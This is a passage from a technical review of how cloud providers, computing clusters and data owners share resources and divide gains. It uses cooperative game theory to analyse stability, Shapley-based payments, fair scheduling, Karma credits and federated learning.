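for every such schedule. Game theorists call a game that passes this test balanced. The grand coalition fails here by only 5.5 cents an hour, and an outside subsidy of that size would be enough to give the game a core. Guazzone and colleagues also apply the test to a case with only four servers in all, and the core is empty there too.

Yet the grand coalition is Nash-stable under the Shapley payments. A single provider that leaves can only work alone, which would reduce its earnings from 7.31 to 6.21 or from 4.48 to 4.15, depending on the provider. Leaving never pays more, whatever numbers are used in the model. A merged coalition can always leave every virtual machine where it was, so merging never lowers the total, and a provider that joins always adds at least what it would earn alone. Its Shapley payment is an average of these additions, so it is also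 at least that much.

The two results are compatible because the core allows groups to leave and divide their earnings however they like. Providers 1 and 2 receive 11.79 together in the grand coalition and could earn 12.08 as a pair. But if the pair also had to use the Shapley value, provider 1 would get 7.07 instead of 7.31 and would refuse to leave. With the division rule fixed for every coalition, no pair would leave, so the grand coalition is core-stable as well as Nash-stable. It becomes vulnerable only if provider 2 can offer provider 1 more, such as 7.45, and keep the remaining 4.63. Provider 3 could then outbid provider 2, and the bidding would continue without end. A federation's contract can set a division rule for its members, but it is hard to see how it could bind two companies that have left.

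A right to refuse newcomers also changes the outcome. If providers 1 and 2 have already paired up, provider 1 would welcome provider 3, but provider 2's payment would fall from 5.01 to 4.48. If provider 2 can veto provider 3's entry, the partition is individually stable and earns 16.23 in total, 4 cents less than the grand coalition. In this example, how the providers divide the money affects them much more than which coalition forms.

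### Does the algorithm reach a stable partition?

Guazzone and colleagues let the providers form coalitions without a coordinator. Each provider starts alone. The providers then take turns looking for an existing coalition that would pay them more, and move there without asking their old or new partners for permission. Each provider also keeps a list of the coalitions it has left and treats them as infinitely bad, so that it doesn't cycle through the same ones. The paper gives a proof that these moves always end in a Nash-stable partition.

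The proof shows only that, when the moves stop, no provider wants to move under its restricted preferences, which exclude every coalition on its list. A provider might still earn more in a coalition it once left.

The argument that the moves must stop has a gap too, because each list contains only the coalitions that the provider itself chose to leave. In the previous section's example, X wants to work with Y, but Y prefers to work alone. X joins Y, and Y leaves. X never chose to leave the pair and Y never chose to give up working alone, so the lists allow them to repeat these moves forever.

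Shapley payments solve both problems if we drop the lists. The Shapley potential then guarantees that selfish moves end in a Nash-stable partition, so the lists are unnecessary. They could also do harm by preventing a provider from returning to a coalition when that would be profitable.

### The simulated gains

Guazzone and colleagues simulated 400 scenarios with four providers. Three providers each owned 40 servers of a single type, and the fourth owned a mixture. The number of virtual machines varied at random. Compared with working alone, forming coalitions cut electricity use by an average of 21.6% (range 11.3% to 33.6%) and raised total profit by an average of 10.5% (range 5.1% to 20.1%). No provider earned less than it would have alone. The average gain was largest for provider 3, whose servers used the most power, at 22.8%, compared with 4.3% for provider 4.

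One scenario, which the paper traces in detail, has two Nash-stable partitions:

| Partition | Total ($/hour) | Gain over working alone | Payments to 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All apart | 11.95 | – | 4.28, 3.45, 3.84, 0.38 |
| 1 with 3, and 2 with 4 | 13.92 | 16.5% | 5.01, 3.70, 4.57, 0.63 |
| All together | 14.01 | 17.2% | 4.78, 3.78, 4.76, 0.68 |

Guazzone and colleagues put the gain from the two pairs at about 10%, but their own coalition values give 16.5%. The price of anarchy is only 14.01/13.92, or about 1.006. Provider 3 first joins provider 1. Provider 2 can then earn 3.70 by joining either that pair or provider 4, and the final partition depends on this near-tie. If provider 2 joins the pair, provider 4 follows and the grand coalition forms.

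The grand coalition in this scenario has a core, but the Shapley payments lie just outside it. They give providers 1 and 3 a total of 9.54, while the two could earn 9.59 as a pair. Payments of 4.80, 3.70, 4.81 and 0.70 would give no group a reason to leave. A small change in payments can sometimes make an unstable division stable, though no change would do so in the three-provider example.

The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. All the examples price electricity at 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is high for a large industrial customer. In the three-provider example with the empty core, sharing raises total profit by 12.1%, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the gain would be only 1.7%, because electricity would be a much smaller part of the providers' costs. The simulations also assume that a server takes about 300 microseconds to switch on or off, while a full restart usually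 takes minutes. However, all providers pay the same electricity price, so the results leave out any gain from moving work to places where power is cheaper.

The model also omits coordination costs, which is why merging never hurts. It doesn't account for federations that compete for the same customers.

### A broker that merges and splits federations

*Cloud Federations in the Sky*, by Mashayekhy, Nejad and Grosu, instead considers a customer who wants more computing power than any single provider has free, so providers must team up to serve this one request. A trusted broker chooses the team, collects the customer's payment and divides the profit.

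The core can also be empty here because one provider is superfluous. In their example, the request needs 11 processor cores and each of three identical providers has 8. No provider can serve it alone, any two earn 24 cents from it, and all three together also earn 24 cents. For the core to be non-empty, the grand coalition would have to earn at least 36 cents, which is half the sum of what the three pairs earn. However two providers split the 24 cents, the third can undercut one of them.

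The broker looks for a team by applying two rules repeatedly, beginning with all providers apart:

- Merge: two federations join if the combined federation earns more than either of them did separately.
- Split: a federation breaks in two if one part alone can earn at least as much as the whole, whatever happens to the other part.

When no further split is possible, the broker gives the request to the federation with the highest profit. In the example, two providers merge and earn 24 cents. The third provider stays out because adding it would not raise the profit.

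Both rules compare federations by their total profit, not by each member's share. This suits a broker that wants the most profitable team, but a self-interested provider might prefer a large share of a smaller profit. Mashayekhy and colleagues therefore prove only a limited form of stability, that no member can leave the chosen federation without making at least one member worse off. This means the federation has no superfluous members, but a member might still earn more elsewhere. If two providers in the example take 12 cents each, the excluded one can offer either of them 13 cents to join it instead, and keep 11.

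They divide the profit in proportion to the Banzhaf value, which averages what a provider adds to each possible coalition, with equal weight on every coalition. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to every order in which providers could join. To save time, the broker estimates the Banzhaf value from only the federations it checked while merging and splitting. In simulations with eight providers, it checked 48 of the 255 possible federations on average. This made the procedure about a hundred times faster than an exhaustive search, with almost the same total profit. Randomly chosen federations earned less than half as much.

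The shortcut had a larger effect on individual payments, which differed from those in the exhaustive search by an average of 17% for small, medium and large requests, and 6% for the largest ones. A provider's income therefore depends partly on which mergers the broker tried, and a provider that receives too little has grounds for complaint. The broker also relies on providers to report their costs and spare capacity truthfully.

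### Do members share as much as they should?

Guazzone and colleagues assume that the members of a coalition will carry out the cheapest plan. In *Economics Models and Policies for Cloud Federations*, Darzanos, Koutsopoulos and Stamoulis instead let each provider decide how much of its work to forward to others. Customers pay more for faster service, so a busy provider can gain by sending tasks to one with a shorter queue. But the receiving provider then pays for more electricity and serves its own customers more slowly.

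In the simulations, selfish choices lead to the same result as full cooperation if the providers divide the total profit by the Shapley value. With n providers, the Shapley value gives the grand coalition's profit a weight of 1/n in each provider's payment, and the values of the smaller coalitions don't depend on what the provider does now. Each provider therefore receives 1/n of any increase in the total and has no reason to forward too little or too much. This works only if the total includes everyone's costs. A provider that bears a cost the others can't see will hold back, like the owner of the extra truck in the delivery example.

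Darzanos and colleagues also consider a federation in which each provider sets its own price for accepting a task. A "selfishness factor" between 0 and 1 determines how much the provider adds to the price that would cover its estimated losses. The federation earns as much as under full cooperation when the factor is 0, but at 1 prices are so high that no provider forwards tasks and the benefit of federating disappears.

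The gain from sharing depends on how unequal the providers' workloads are. When one of two identical providers was at 70% of its capacity and the other was lightly loaded, sharing raised their total profit by roughly 80% to 200%. Sharing did not raise profit when both were equally busy.

### Providers at the edge of the network

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Coalition Formation in Fog Provider Federations* (Anglano, Canonico and colleagues, 2018) adapts the server-sharing model to fog computing, in which small data centres near the users process data from devices such as cameras and traffic lights. These uses need quick responses, so a provider pays a penalty whenever it runs too few virtual machines to meet an agreed response time. A coalition's value is its revenue minus electricity costs and penalties.

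The simulations use three identical providers. None has better servers to offer, so cooperation can only help by putting the work on fewer servers. If each provider uses 10% of one server, the three servers draw 110 watts each, or 330 in total. A single server can do all the work on 130 watts. At 90% load, each provider needs its own server. The grand coalition therefore formed and raised profit at low loads, but cooperation brought no gain at high loads. This differs from the queueing model, in which a busy provider can still gain if another one is idle.

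Anglano and colleagues also change the division rule, replacing the Shapley value with symmetric pair values like those in the previous section, which they set with a linear program. A provider's payment is what it earns alone plus its pair values with the other members of its coalition, so a Nash-stable partition always exists. But the payments may add up to less than the coalition earns, and the resulting partition may be worse than necessary.

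Both problems appear in the paper's worked example, which has three providers (all figures here are in thousandths of the paper's unit). Each provider loses 2 alone. Together, providers 1 and 2 lose 1, providers 1 and 3 lose 5, providers 2 and 3 lose 3, and all three lose 3.5. The program sets the pair values at 1.25 for providers 1 and 2, −0.5 for providers 1 and 3, and 0.5 for providers 2 and 3. As a pair, providers 1 and 2 would each be assigned a loss of 0.75 (2 minus 1.25), or 1.5 in total, although they lose only 1.

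In the run the paper describes, the providers end up in the grand coalition and lose a total of 3.5. They would lose only 3 if provider 3 worked alone, but provider 3 has no reason to leave, because its two pair values cancel out and it loses 2 either way. Under the Shapley value, it would lose 2.17 in the grand coalition, so it would leave, and the other two would stay together at the system optimum. The Shapley value would also divide exactly what each coalition earns. Using pair values doesn't save work either, because both methods need the value of every coalition.

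### Charging members who come and go

The models so far assume that the servers already exist. When parties must first pay for new equipment, a departure does more damage, but requiring a long commitment may deter them from joining. *Co-Investment with Dynamic Participation under Unforeseeable Opportunity Costs* (Sakr, Araldo and colleagues, 2025) proposes entry fees and exit penalties as a compromise. In its model, a network operator builds small data centres near its users, and several service providers, such as video platforms, share the costs and revenues. Once a year, each party learns what it could earn elsewhere and decides whether to join, stay or leave.

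The members divide each year's profit by the Shapley value. Anyone who joins may have to pay a fee, and anyone who leaves a penalty, to compensate continuing members whose payments fall as a result. The fees and penalties must add up to the compensation, and a market regulator sets them within the range that satisfies the model's conditions. In one simulated run, a service provider paid a fee to join in the second year because its arrival reduced another provider's payment. In the third year demand fell, three service providers left, and their penalties helped to compensate the operator, which had to resell unused capacity.

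Sakr and colleagues simulated a five-year investment and compared this flexible scheme with two in which members commit for the whole period. A fixed membership with adjustable capacity earned more in total when outside options were poor, because frequent entry and exit has costs, but flexible membership did clearly better when outside options were good. At an average outside option of $375,000, some coalitions still formed under the flexible scheme, while nobody joined the fixed ones.

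A fee from the newcomer isn't always enough to make an efficient entry acceptable. In the three-provider server example, if provider 3 joined providers 1 and 2, it would gain 33 cents an hour, provider 1 would gain 24 and provider 2 would lose 53. The total would rise by 4 cents, but provider 3's gain is too small to cover provider 2's loss. For everyone to benefit, provider 1 would have to contribute too, although it neither joins nor leaves.

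The scheme also assumes that parties report their outside options truthfully. A party that wants to leave might understate what it will earn elsewhere if that lowers its penalty. Sakr and colleagues leave such misreporting to future work.

They claim that each year's coalition has a non-empty core, because in their investment model a party adds more to a large coalition than to a small one. This is not true of server sharing, where provider 3 adds 4.34 to provider 2 alone but only 4.19 to providers 1 and 2 together.

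Uncertain revenue can destabilize a coalition that looks stable in advance. Sakr, Araldo and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory*, calculate a lower bound on the probability that no group will do better outside the grand coalition. This bound reaches 1 when the service providers are of similar size, but can be too low to be informative when revenues vary a lot.

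### Commercial federations

Providers have formed commercial federations, but the known examples look more like marketplaces or shared platforms than pools that divide a joint profit. Darzanos and colleagues describe the OnApp Federation, whose members buy and sell capacity on demand through a shared market. They also mention the EGI Federated Cloud, which links academic clouds for scientific work.

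Fulcrum, a recent European project, has a similar form. It is an exchange through which cloud providers can combine their services, and it resulted from a €1 million investment in open-source software for distributed clouds by CISPE, a trade association of cloud providers. More than 15 CISPE members take part. Regional providers use Fulcrum to trade computing and network capacity commercially, under rules set by a neutral foundation, according to Metaform's *Opiquad and Fulcrum*. The project was still at an early stage in October 2025, when the Italian software company Engineering (2025) described it as creating the technical, commercial and legal foundations for pooling. Its code was in "active development", according to heise online's *EU cloud association CISPE calls for services to be made "Trump-proof"*.

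Other projects are further along. Eight European organisations back Virt8ra, a shared platform already operating in six countries, according to ITPro's *EU tech firms team up to launch 'Virt8ra' sovereign edge cloud platform*. OpenNebula Systems' *Europe Launches Its First Federated AI Factory* (2025) announced Fact8ra, which combines computing resources from several providers to run open-source language models. Fact8ra is part of a €3 billion European cloud programme, so public support has helped bring providers together. The European Commission presented another federated system, EURO-3C, in March 2026, according to Wicho's *La Comisión Europea presenta EURO-3C* (2026).

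The main motive for these projects is independence from American companies. A 2026 proposal published by the Council of the EU warns of a pronounced dependence on a few non-European providers. That dependence gives smaller providers a reason to federate, but also leaves them with fewer customers to share. The largest companies don't need to federate to save energy, because they can move work among their own data centres without splitting the profit.

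Providers also can't move virtual machines freely unless their systems work together. Fraunhofer's *Sovereign Cloud-Edge Services for Europe’s Technological Independence* (2026) describes a blueprint for this that was still under development in July 2026. Sakr and colleagues attribute the lack of large-scale deployment at the edge of the network to the high cost of the equipment, which the network operator would have to pay for while service providers collect most of the revenue.

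The data these models require may explain why existing federations prefer trading to profit sharing. Calculating Shapley payments for eight providers requires the values of 255 coalitions, and therefore the workloads, servers and electricity costs of competing companies. A provider that sells spare capacity only has to name a price and can keep its costs private, though some worthwhile exchanges won't happen if it sets the price too high.

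## Organisations that share a computing cluster without paying each other

The cloud providers in the previous section could pay each other, but universities and research institutes that pool their computers usually don't. Skowron and Rzadca (2013) argue in *Non-monetary fair scheduling* that even mentioning money makes people less willing to cooperate, and that pricing a computing job may be as hard as scheduling the jobs fairly. Without payments, a pool can reward its members only with computing time, so what each member gains depends on whose jobs run, when, and on which machines.

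### No organisation may finish later than it would alone

Pascual, Rzadca and Trystram introduced the basic model in 2007. Several organisations each own some machines and have some jobs, and any job can run on anyone's machine. Each organisation wants its own last job to finish as early as possible. The scheduler tries to finish the whole pool's last job as early as possible, subject to an individual rationality condition measured in time instead of money, which is that no organisation finishes later than it would on its own machines.

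If one of n organisations with identical clusters has all the work, it may need n times as long alone as it would with everybody's machines. Only the busy organisation gains in that case, but *Efficiency and Equity in the Multi Organization Scheduling Problem* (Durand and Pascual, 2021) shows that all members can gain at once. Suppose A has two one-hour jobs, B has twenty, and each owns one machine. Alone, A finishes after 2 hours and B after 20. If each machine runs one of A's jobs and then ten of B's, A finishes after 1 hour and B after 11. In similar examples with n organisations, all of them finish almost n times sooner, and no pool can speed up every member by more than a factor of n.

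However, the condition can delay the last job. *Multi-organization scheduling approximation algorithms* (Cohen, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with four organisations that have one machine each. A has two four-hour jobs, and B, C and D have four one-hour jobs each. Alone, A finishes after 8 hours and the others after 4. Together, they can complete all 20 hours of work in 5 hours if A's jobs run on different machines, but some of the short jobs then end in the fifth hour, later than their owners would have finished alone. To complete all twelve short jobs within 4 hours, the scheduler has to run two of them before each long job, so the long jobs end after 6 hours instead of 5.

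Even this schedule works only if the organisations follow it, and each could still put its own jobs first on the machine it controls. Cohen and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that no machine may start another organisation's job until all its owner's jobs have started. In the example, this removes the benefit of sharing, because one of A's long jobs has to wait 4 hours whichever machine runs it, so the last job ends after 8 hours.

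| Conditions on the schedule | Last job ends, 4 organisations | Last job ends, N organisations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | N + 1 |
| Nobody finishes later than alone | 6 hours | 3N/2 |
| Owners' jobs also come first | 8 hours | 2N |

In the last column, A's two jobs take N hours each and every other organisation has N short jobs. As N grows, the first condition multiplies the finishing time in this example by a factor approaching 3/2, and the two conditions together by a factor approaching 2. Durand and Pascual later found examples in which the first condition alone nearly doubles the finishing time.

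A simple procedure shows that the loss cannot exceed a factor of 2. Each organisation plans its own jobs on its own machines, and whenever a machine becomes idle, it takes over a job that is still waiting elsewhere. No job starts later than its owner planned, so nobody is worse off, and owners' jobs still come first. All machines are busy until the job that finishes last has started, so that job starts no later than the total work divided by the number of machines. The best possible schedule takes at least that long, and at least as long as the job itself, so the job ends within twice the best possible time. The protection against queue-jumping added 2 hours in the example, but it doesn't raise the worst-case ratio.

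Typical losses are much smaller. Cohen and colleagues simulated 20,000 random cases with 20 organisations and 100 jobs. The schedules from their best procedure finished, on average, less than 30% later than a theoretical minimum that ignores both conditions, and came close to that minimum when there were many more jobs. Jobs that need several processors at once are harder to fit together. *Approximation Algorithms for the Multi-Organization Scheduling Problem* gives a procedure for these jobs whose schedules take at most three times as long as the best one.

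Dropping the condition would not be acceptable. Durand and Pascual show that the fastest schedule for a pool of m machines can make one organisation finish m − 1 times later than it would alone. Allowing a small delay is more useful. If every organisation accepts a delay of, say, 1%, and the number of organisations is fixed, Durand and Pascual's algorithm finds in polynomial time a schedule within 1% of the best one that the original condition allows.

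Whether a schedule makes an organisation worse off also depends on what the organisations care about. Chen, Durand and Hatschka, in *Multi-Organizational Scheduling* (2025), give an example in which one organisation has two machines and three three-hour jobs, and another has one machine and six one-hour jobs. Alone, each finishes after 6 hours. If they share the machines, and each machine runs two short jobs and then a long one, the first organisation finishes after 5 hours and the second after 2, so both gain. But if they care about the sum of the finishing times of all their jobs, perhaps because different researchers are waiting for different results, the first organisation's sum rises from 12 to 15 hours while the second's falls from 21 to 9. The combined sum falls by 9 hours, but the first organisation would refuse, and the second cannot pay it to accept.

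Chen and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, finding the earliest overall finish that meets the condition is harder than the NP-complete problems of the earlier sections. One reason is that it requires working out how soon each organisation could finish alone, which is already a hard problem.

### Priority for organisations that help others

The condition gives no organisation a reason to leave on its own, but it doesn't reward organisations for helping others. In the procedures that Cohen and colleagues tested, the organisation with the least work never gets to move a job elsewhere, so it lends its machine and gains nothing. Skowron and Rzadca propose rewarding help with priority, in proportion to each organisation's Shapley value.

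Organisations that share a cluster without paying each other need a measure of benefit other than money. At time t, an hour of work that started at time s is worth t − s to its owner, so earlier work is worth more. A coalition's value is the total benefit its members would have had by now if they had shared only their own machines. Each organisation's Shapley value in this game measures its contribution. Whenever a machine becomes free, the scheduler starts a job from the organisation whose contribution most exceeds its benefit.

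In one of their examples, A, B and C own one machine each. A and B each have two one-hour jobs, and C has none. After two hours, the coalition values are:

| Coalition | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

On its own, A runs one job at time 0 and one at time 1, which gives 2 + 1 = 3. With C's machine it can start both at once, which gives 4. The Shapley contributions are 3.17 for A, 3.17 for B and 0.67 for C. If both of A's jobs and one of B's start immediately, and B's other job starts an hour later, A's benefit is 4, B's is 3 and C's is 0. If all three then submit new jobs, C goes first because its contribution exceeds its benefit by 0.67, B is next with a difference of 0.17, and A is last because its benefit exceeds its contribution by 0.83.

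This rewards C, but it may not keep the group together. A and C's contributions total 3.83, but they could produce 4 as a pair. The only division in the core is 3 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, which credits C with the whole gain from its machine.

The measure of benefit also has to resist manipulation. A common alternative, the average time between submitting a job and getting the result, favours short jobs, so an organisation could gain by splitting a long job into pieces. Under Skowron and Rzadca's measure, a two-hour job counts the same as two one-hour jobs run one after the other. They prove that, apart from the choice of constants, no other measure has this property and also treats extra jobs and earlier starts consistently.

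As with the cloud providers, calculating the Shapley value requires the value of every coalition. It takes even more computation here because each value comes from a hypothetical schedule that must also be fair, and so depends on the schedules of all smaller coalitions. With k organisations, the work at each moment grows roughly as 3^k, which is 243 for five organisations and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Calculating even one organisation's contribution is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result accurate enough to tell the right order of priority from its exact reverse.

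Skowron and Rzadca therefore tested two shortcuts. One samples a few random orders in which the organisations could join, and the other credits each machine's owner with the benefit from the jobs that run on it. They compared these with fair share, a popular rule that aims to give each organisation computing time in proportion to the processors it brought, and with round robin, which serves the organisations in turn. They ran the simulations on logs from real computing centres, dividing the users among five organisations. The table shows how much earlier or later a unit of work ran, on average, than in the exact Shapley-based schedule, in the logs' time units.

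| Method | LPC-EGEE (70 processors) | SHARCNET (3,072) | RICC (8,192) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 4,511 | 404 | 10,850 |
| Fair share | 575 | 94 | 2,746 |
| Credit to the machine's owner | 410 | 60 | 1,808 |
| 15 random orders | 562 | 26 | 771 |

Both shortcuts came closer to the exact schedule than fair share did, though the random-order shortcut was only slightly closer on the smallest system. Fair share rewards an organisation for its processors even if they are free only when nobody needs them. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation larger than the average in every case shown. Since the exact Shapley-based schedule is the standard of comparison, the experiment measures how closely each method matches it, not whether real organisations would consider that schedule fairer or stay in the pool because of it.

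Fairness of this kind wastes a limited amount of capacity, because the scheduler never leaves a machine idle while a job is waiting. Suppose four machines have four three-hour jobs and two six-hour jobs. If the long jobs start first, all machines are busy for six hours. If the owner of the short jobs has priority, two machines stand idle for the last three of those hours, and the pool uses only 75% of its capacity. Skowron and Rzadca prove that utilisation under any order of priority is at least three quarters of the best possible, as long as the machines are identical and each job needs only one.

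### Tasks that need both processors and memory

So far we have assumed that each job occupies a whole machine. In large clusters, many tasks share a machine, and some need mostly processors while others need mostly memory. Equal shares of everything would then leave each user with some resources it can't use. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule that makes users' dominant shares as equal as possible. A user's dominant resource is the one of which it has the largest fraction, and that fraction is its dominant share.

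Their example has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of user 2's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. A task takes up 4/18 = 2/9 of the memory for user 1 and 3/9 = 1/3 of the processors for user 2. The scheduler always starts a task for the user with the smaller dominant share:

| Task started for | Dominant share of user 1 | Dominant share of user 2 | Processors used | Memory used |
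|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 2/9 | 0 | 1 | 4 GB |
| User 2 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4 | 5 GB |
| User 1 | 4/9 | 3/9 | 5 | 9 GB |
| User 2 | 4/9 | 6/9 | 8 | 10 GB |
| User 1 | 6/9 | 6/9 | 9 | 14 GB |

All the processors are now in use. User 1 runs three tasks, user 2 runs two, and each has two thirds of its dominant resource. If each had a private half of the cluster instead, with 4.5 processors and 9 GB, user 1 would run out of memory at 2.25 tasks and user 2 would run out of processors at 1.5.

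Each of n users does at least as well under the rule as with a private nth of the cluster, a property called the sharing incentive. Suppose all n users still want to run tasks and have the same dominant share, below 1/n. Each then uses less than 1/n of every resource, so some of every resource is left and the scheduler can raise everyone's share. It can stop only when the dominant shares have reached at least 1/n, and a private nth of the cluster could never give a user more than 1/n of its dominant resource. The argument assumes divisible tasks, and tasks that can't be divided can cause small deviations.

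Other reasonable-looking rules lack this property. One adds up each user's fractions of all resources and equalises the sums. Ghodsi and colleagues apply it to a cluster with 70 processors and 70 GB, where one user's tasks each need 2 processors and 2 GB and another's each need 1 processor and 2 GB. The first user gets to run 15 tasks, but could run 17.5 with half the cluster to itself.

Users can also cheat by misreporting what their tasks need. In another case that Ghodsi and colleagues report, a search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, and some users ran pointless loops to qualify. Dominant resource fairness is strategy-proof, meaning that no user can run more tasks by misreporting its needs. A market in which users start with equal shares and trade them is not strategy-proof. In the example with 9 processors, the market would let user 1 run 4.09 tasks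 and user 2 run 1.64. Their total would be higher than under dominant resource fairness, which lets them run 3 and 2, and both would still run more than with private halves. But if user 2 claimed to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, it could run 1.8 tasks, while user 1 would fall to 3.6. The same lie would change nothing under dominant resource fairness, because processors would still be user 2's dominant resource.

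The rule has become common in cluster computing, according to *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025), which proposes a faster way to approximate it. But the sharing incentive compares what each user gets from the pool with an equal split of the resources, which is not necessarily what that user brought. If user 2 had owned all 9 processors and 3 GB of memory, it could have run three tasks alone, so getting only two from the pool would give it a reason to leave. The property therefore suits independent owners less well than departments sharing a cluster that their employer bought. Weights can give some users larger shares, but somebody then has to decide how much each contribution is worth.

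Adding hardware can also hurt a member. If somebody adds another 9 GB of memory to the cluster in the example, each of user 1's tasks takes up a smaller fraction of the total memory, so user 1 is entitled to run more of them. If tasks are divisible, user 1 now runs 3.86 tasks, and user 2 drops from 2 to 1.71. Together they use about 17 GB, so the original memory would have been enough. Ghodsi and colleagues note that no rule can prevent such losses while also guaranteeing the sharing incentive and leaving no useful capacity idle.

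### Credits for unused capacity

Dominant resource fairness allocates resources based only on current demand, so a user that needs little this week and a lot next week gets no credit for having used less. Such swings in demand are common. Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023), in *Karma*, analysed two large sets of usage records, from Google and the database company Snowflake. For 40% to 70% of users, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average.

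Karma is a scheduler that remembers who has held back. It divides a single resource, such as memory, into equal slices and reallocates them in each period. Every user has a fair share of f slices, of which a fraction α is guaranteed. The remaining slices are open to everyone, and users also lend out guaranteed slices that they don't need. Credits determine who may borrow:

- Each user receives (1 − α) × f free credits per period, as compensation for the part of its fair share that isn't guaranteed.
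- A lender earns one credit for each guaranteed slice that somebody else borrows.
- A borrower pays one credit for each slice beyond its guaranteed share.
- When there are too few slices, the next one always goes to the borrower with the most credits. When there are plenty, borrowers take lent slices first, starting with those of the lender that has the fewest credits.

Vuppalapati and colleagues illustrate this with three users who share six slices. Each has a fair share of two slices, one of them guaranteed, and starts with six credits. All three users want the same total over five periods, but one of them, C, wants most of it late. The usual alternative, max-min fairness, makes the smallest allocation in each period as large as possible, without giving anyone more than they ask for.

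| Period | Max-min fairness: slices for A, B, C | Karma: slices for A, B, C | Karma: credits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 4, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 6, 7, 11 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Total | 10, 9, 5 | 8, 8, 8 | |

Both methods hand out 24 slices in total. Under max-min fairness, C gets half as much as A because it wants slices when the others do too. Under Karma, C goes first in periods 4 and 5 because it has saved up credits.

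Vuppalapati and colleagues also tested Karma on a shared memory cache, using the recorded demands of 100 Snowflake users over 15 minutes. Karma and max-min fairness both used about 95% of the memory, and overall speed was about the same. But Karma spread the benefits much more evenly. The share of total demand met was 1.5 times as high for the best-off user as for the worst-off, compared with about 4 times under max-min fairness. The gap in speed between the median user and the slowest shrank by a factor of 2.4.

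The test also included users who hoarded, always asking for at least their fair share even when they needed less. When these users switched to honest requests, Karma met 1.17 to 1.6 times as much of their demand. The gain was largest when most of the others were still hoarding, so users benefited from lending even if they couldn't count on others to do the same.

Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that a user never increases its total useful allocation by asking for more than it needs. It can gain by asking for less, because holding back now gives it priority later, when slices may be scarcer. The gain is at most a factor of 1.5 for a single user with an ordinary fair share, or 2 for a group that colludes, and it requires knowing everyone's future demands. With n users, one that guesses those demands wrong may end up with only 2/(n + 2) of what it would have received by reporting honestly,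 which is 1/51 in a pool of 100.

These proofs cover only the case α = 0, while the experiments guaranteed each user half of its fair share. At α = 0, no user has guaranteed slices to lend, so credits depend only on past use. *Credit Fairness* (2026) notes that Karma is then the same as dynamic max-min fairness, which gives priority to the user that has received the least so far relative to what it put into the pool. A user thus gains as much priority by staying idle when nobody wants its capacity as when everybody does, whereas the Shapley-based scheduler would distinguish between these cases.

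Participants could also exploit Karma by leaving and rejoining. A newcomer starts with the average number of credits, so a heavy borrower could clear its debt by returning under another name. This is hard for a department of a company but easy for an anonymous participant.

Karma also treats every slice as equally valuable to everyone, which is a problem when research teams share expensive hardware for training AI models. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) argues that fixed shares for each team waste capacity because they ignore demand, and that Karma ignores how much different workloads are worth to the organisation. A team with an urgent training run may have to wait behind one with a routine test because the second team has used less so far. *Quota Marketplace* proposes variable prices for training resources instead. Teams can then show how urgent their work is by how much they are willing to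 pay, but somebody has to set each team's budget.

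## Data owners that train a model together

Unlike a machine in a cluster, which can run only one job at a time, a dataset can train models for any number of organisations without being used up. Data owners still have reasons not to hand over their records, such as privacy and the volume of data. Federated learning lets them train a model together while the records stay where they are. In each of many rounds, a coordinator sends the current model to every owner, each owner adjusts it to fit their own data, and the coordinator averages the adjusted versions, giving more weight to owners with more data. Phone makers use the method for word prediction, and hospital networks use it too.

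An owner that joins gets a model trained on more data, but some of that data comes from other owners' patients or customers, so joining can make the owner's predictions worse. If the joint model is good, an owner may want to use it while contributing as little as possible.

### When joining reduces an owner's error

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, treat the choice of partners as a hedonic game in which every owner wants the smallest expected error on its own data. In the simplest case, each hospital wants to know the average effect of a treatment on its own patients. The true average differs from one hospital to the next, and each hospital has measured only a sample of patients. The members of a coalition average their estimates, weighted by sample size. The expected squared error for member j is then

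μ/N + σ² × [ (sum of n(i)² over the other members i) + (N − n(j))² ] / N²

where n(i) is the number of samples that member i has, N is the coalition's total, μ is the average variance of a single measurement and σ² is the variance of the true averages across hospitals. The term μ/N is noise from having too little data, and it shrinks as the coalition gathers more. The rest is bias from the other hospitals' different patients, which is zero for a hospital that works alone.

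If all M members have n samples each, the formula reduces to

σ² + (μ/n − σ²)/M

An owner that works alone has an error of μ/n. As the coalition grows, the error moves towards σ², which is an improvement only if μ/n was larger than σ². The dividing line is therefore n = μ/σ². With μ = 10 and σ² = 1, as in Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, it lies at 10 samples:

| Samples each | Error alone | Two together | Three together |
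|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The grand coalition is the only core-stable partition below the line, and everybody working alone is the only one above it.

Owners of different sizes can disagree about the best partners. Suppose a and b have 5 samples each and c has 25.

| Partition | Error of a | Error of b | Error of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All apart | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
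| ab and c | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| bc and a | 2 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| abc | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

Owner c would prefer a single small partner, which adds data without pulling the estimate far from c's own patients. But a and b do better with each other, because c's data would dominate any estimate they shared with it. The only stable partition is ab and c, whether owners move alone or in groups. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that an individually stable partition always exists when owners come in only two sizes, and give an efficient way to find one. A group of owners may still want to break away from that partition.

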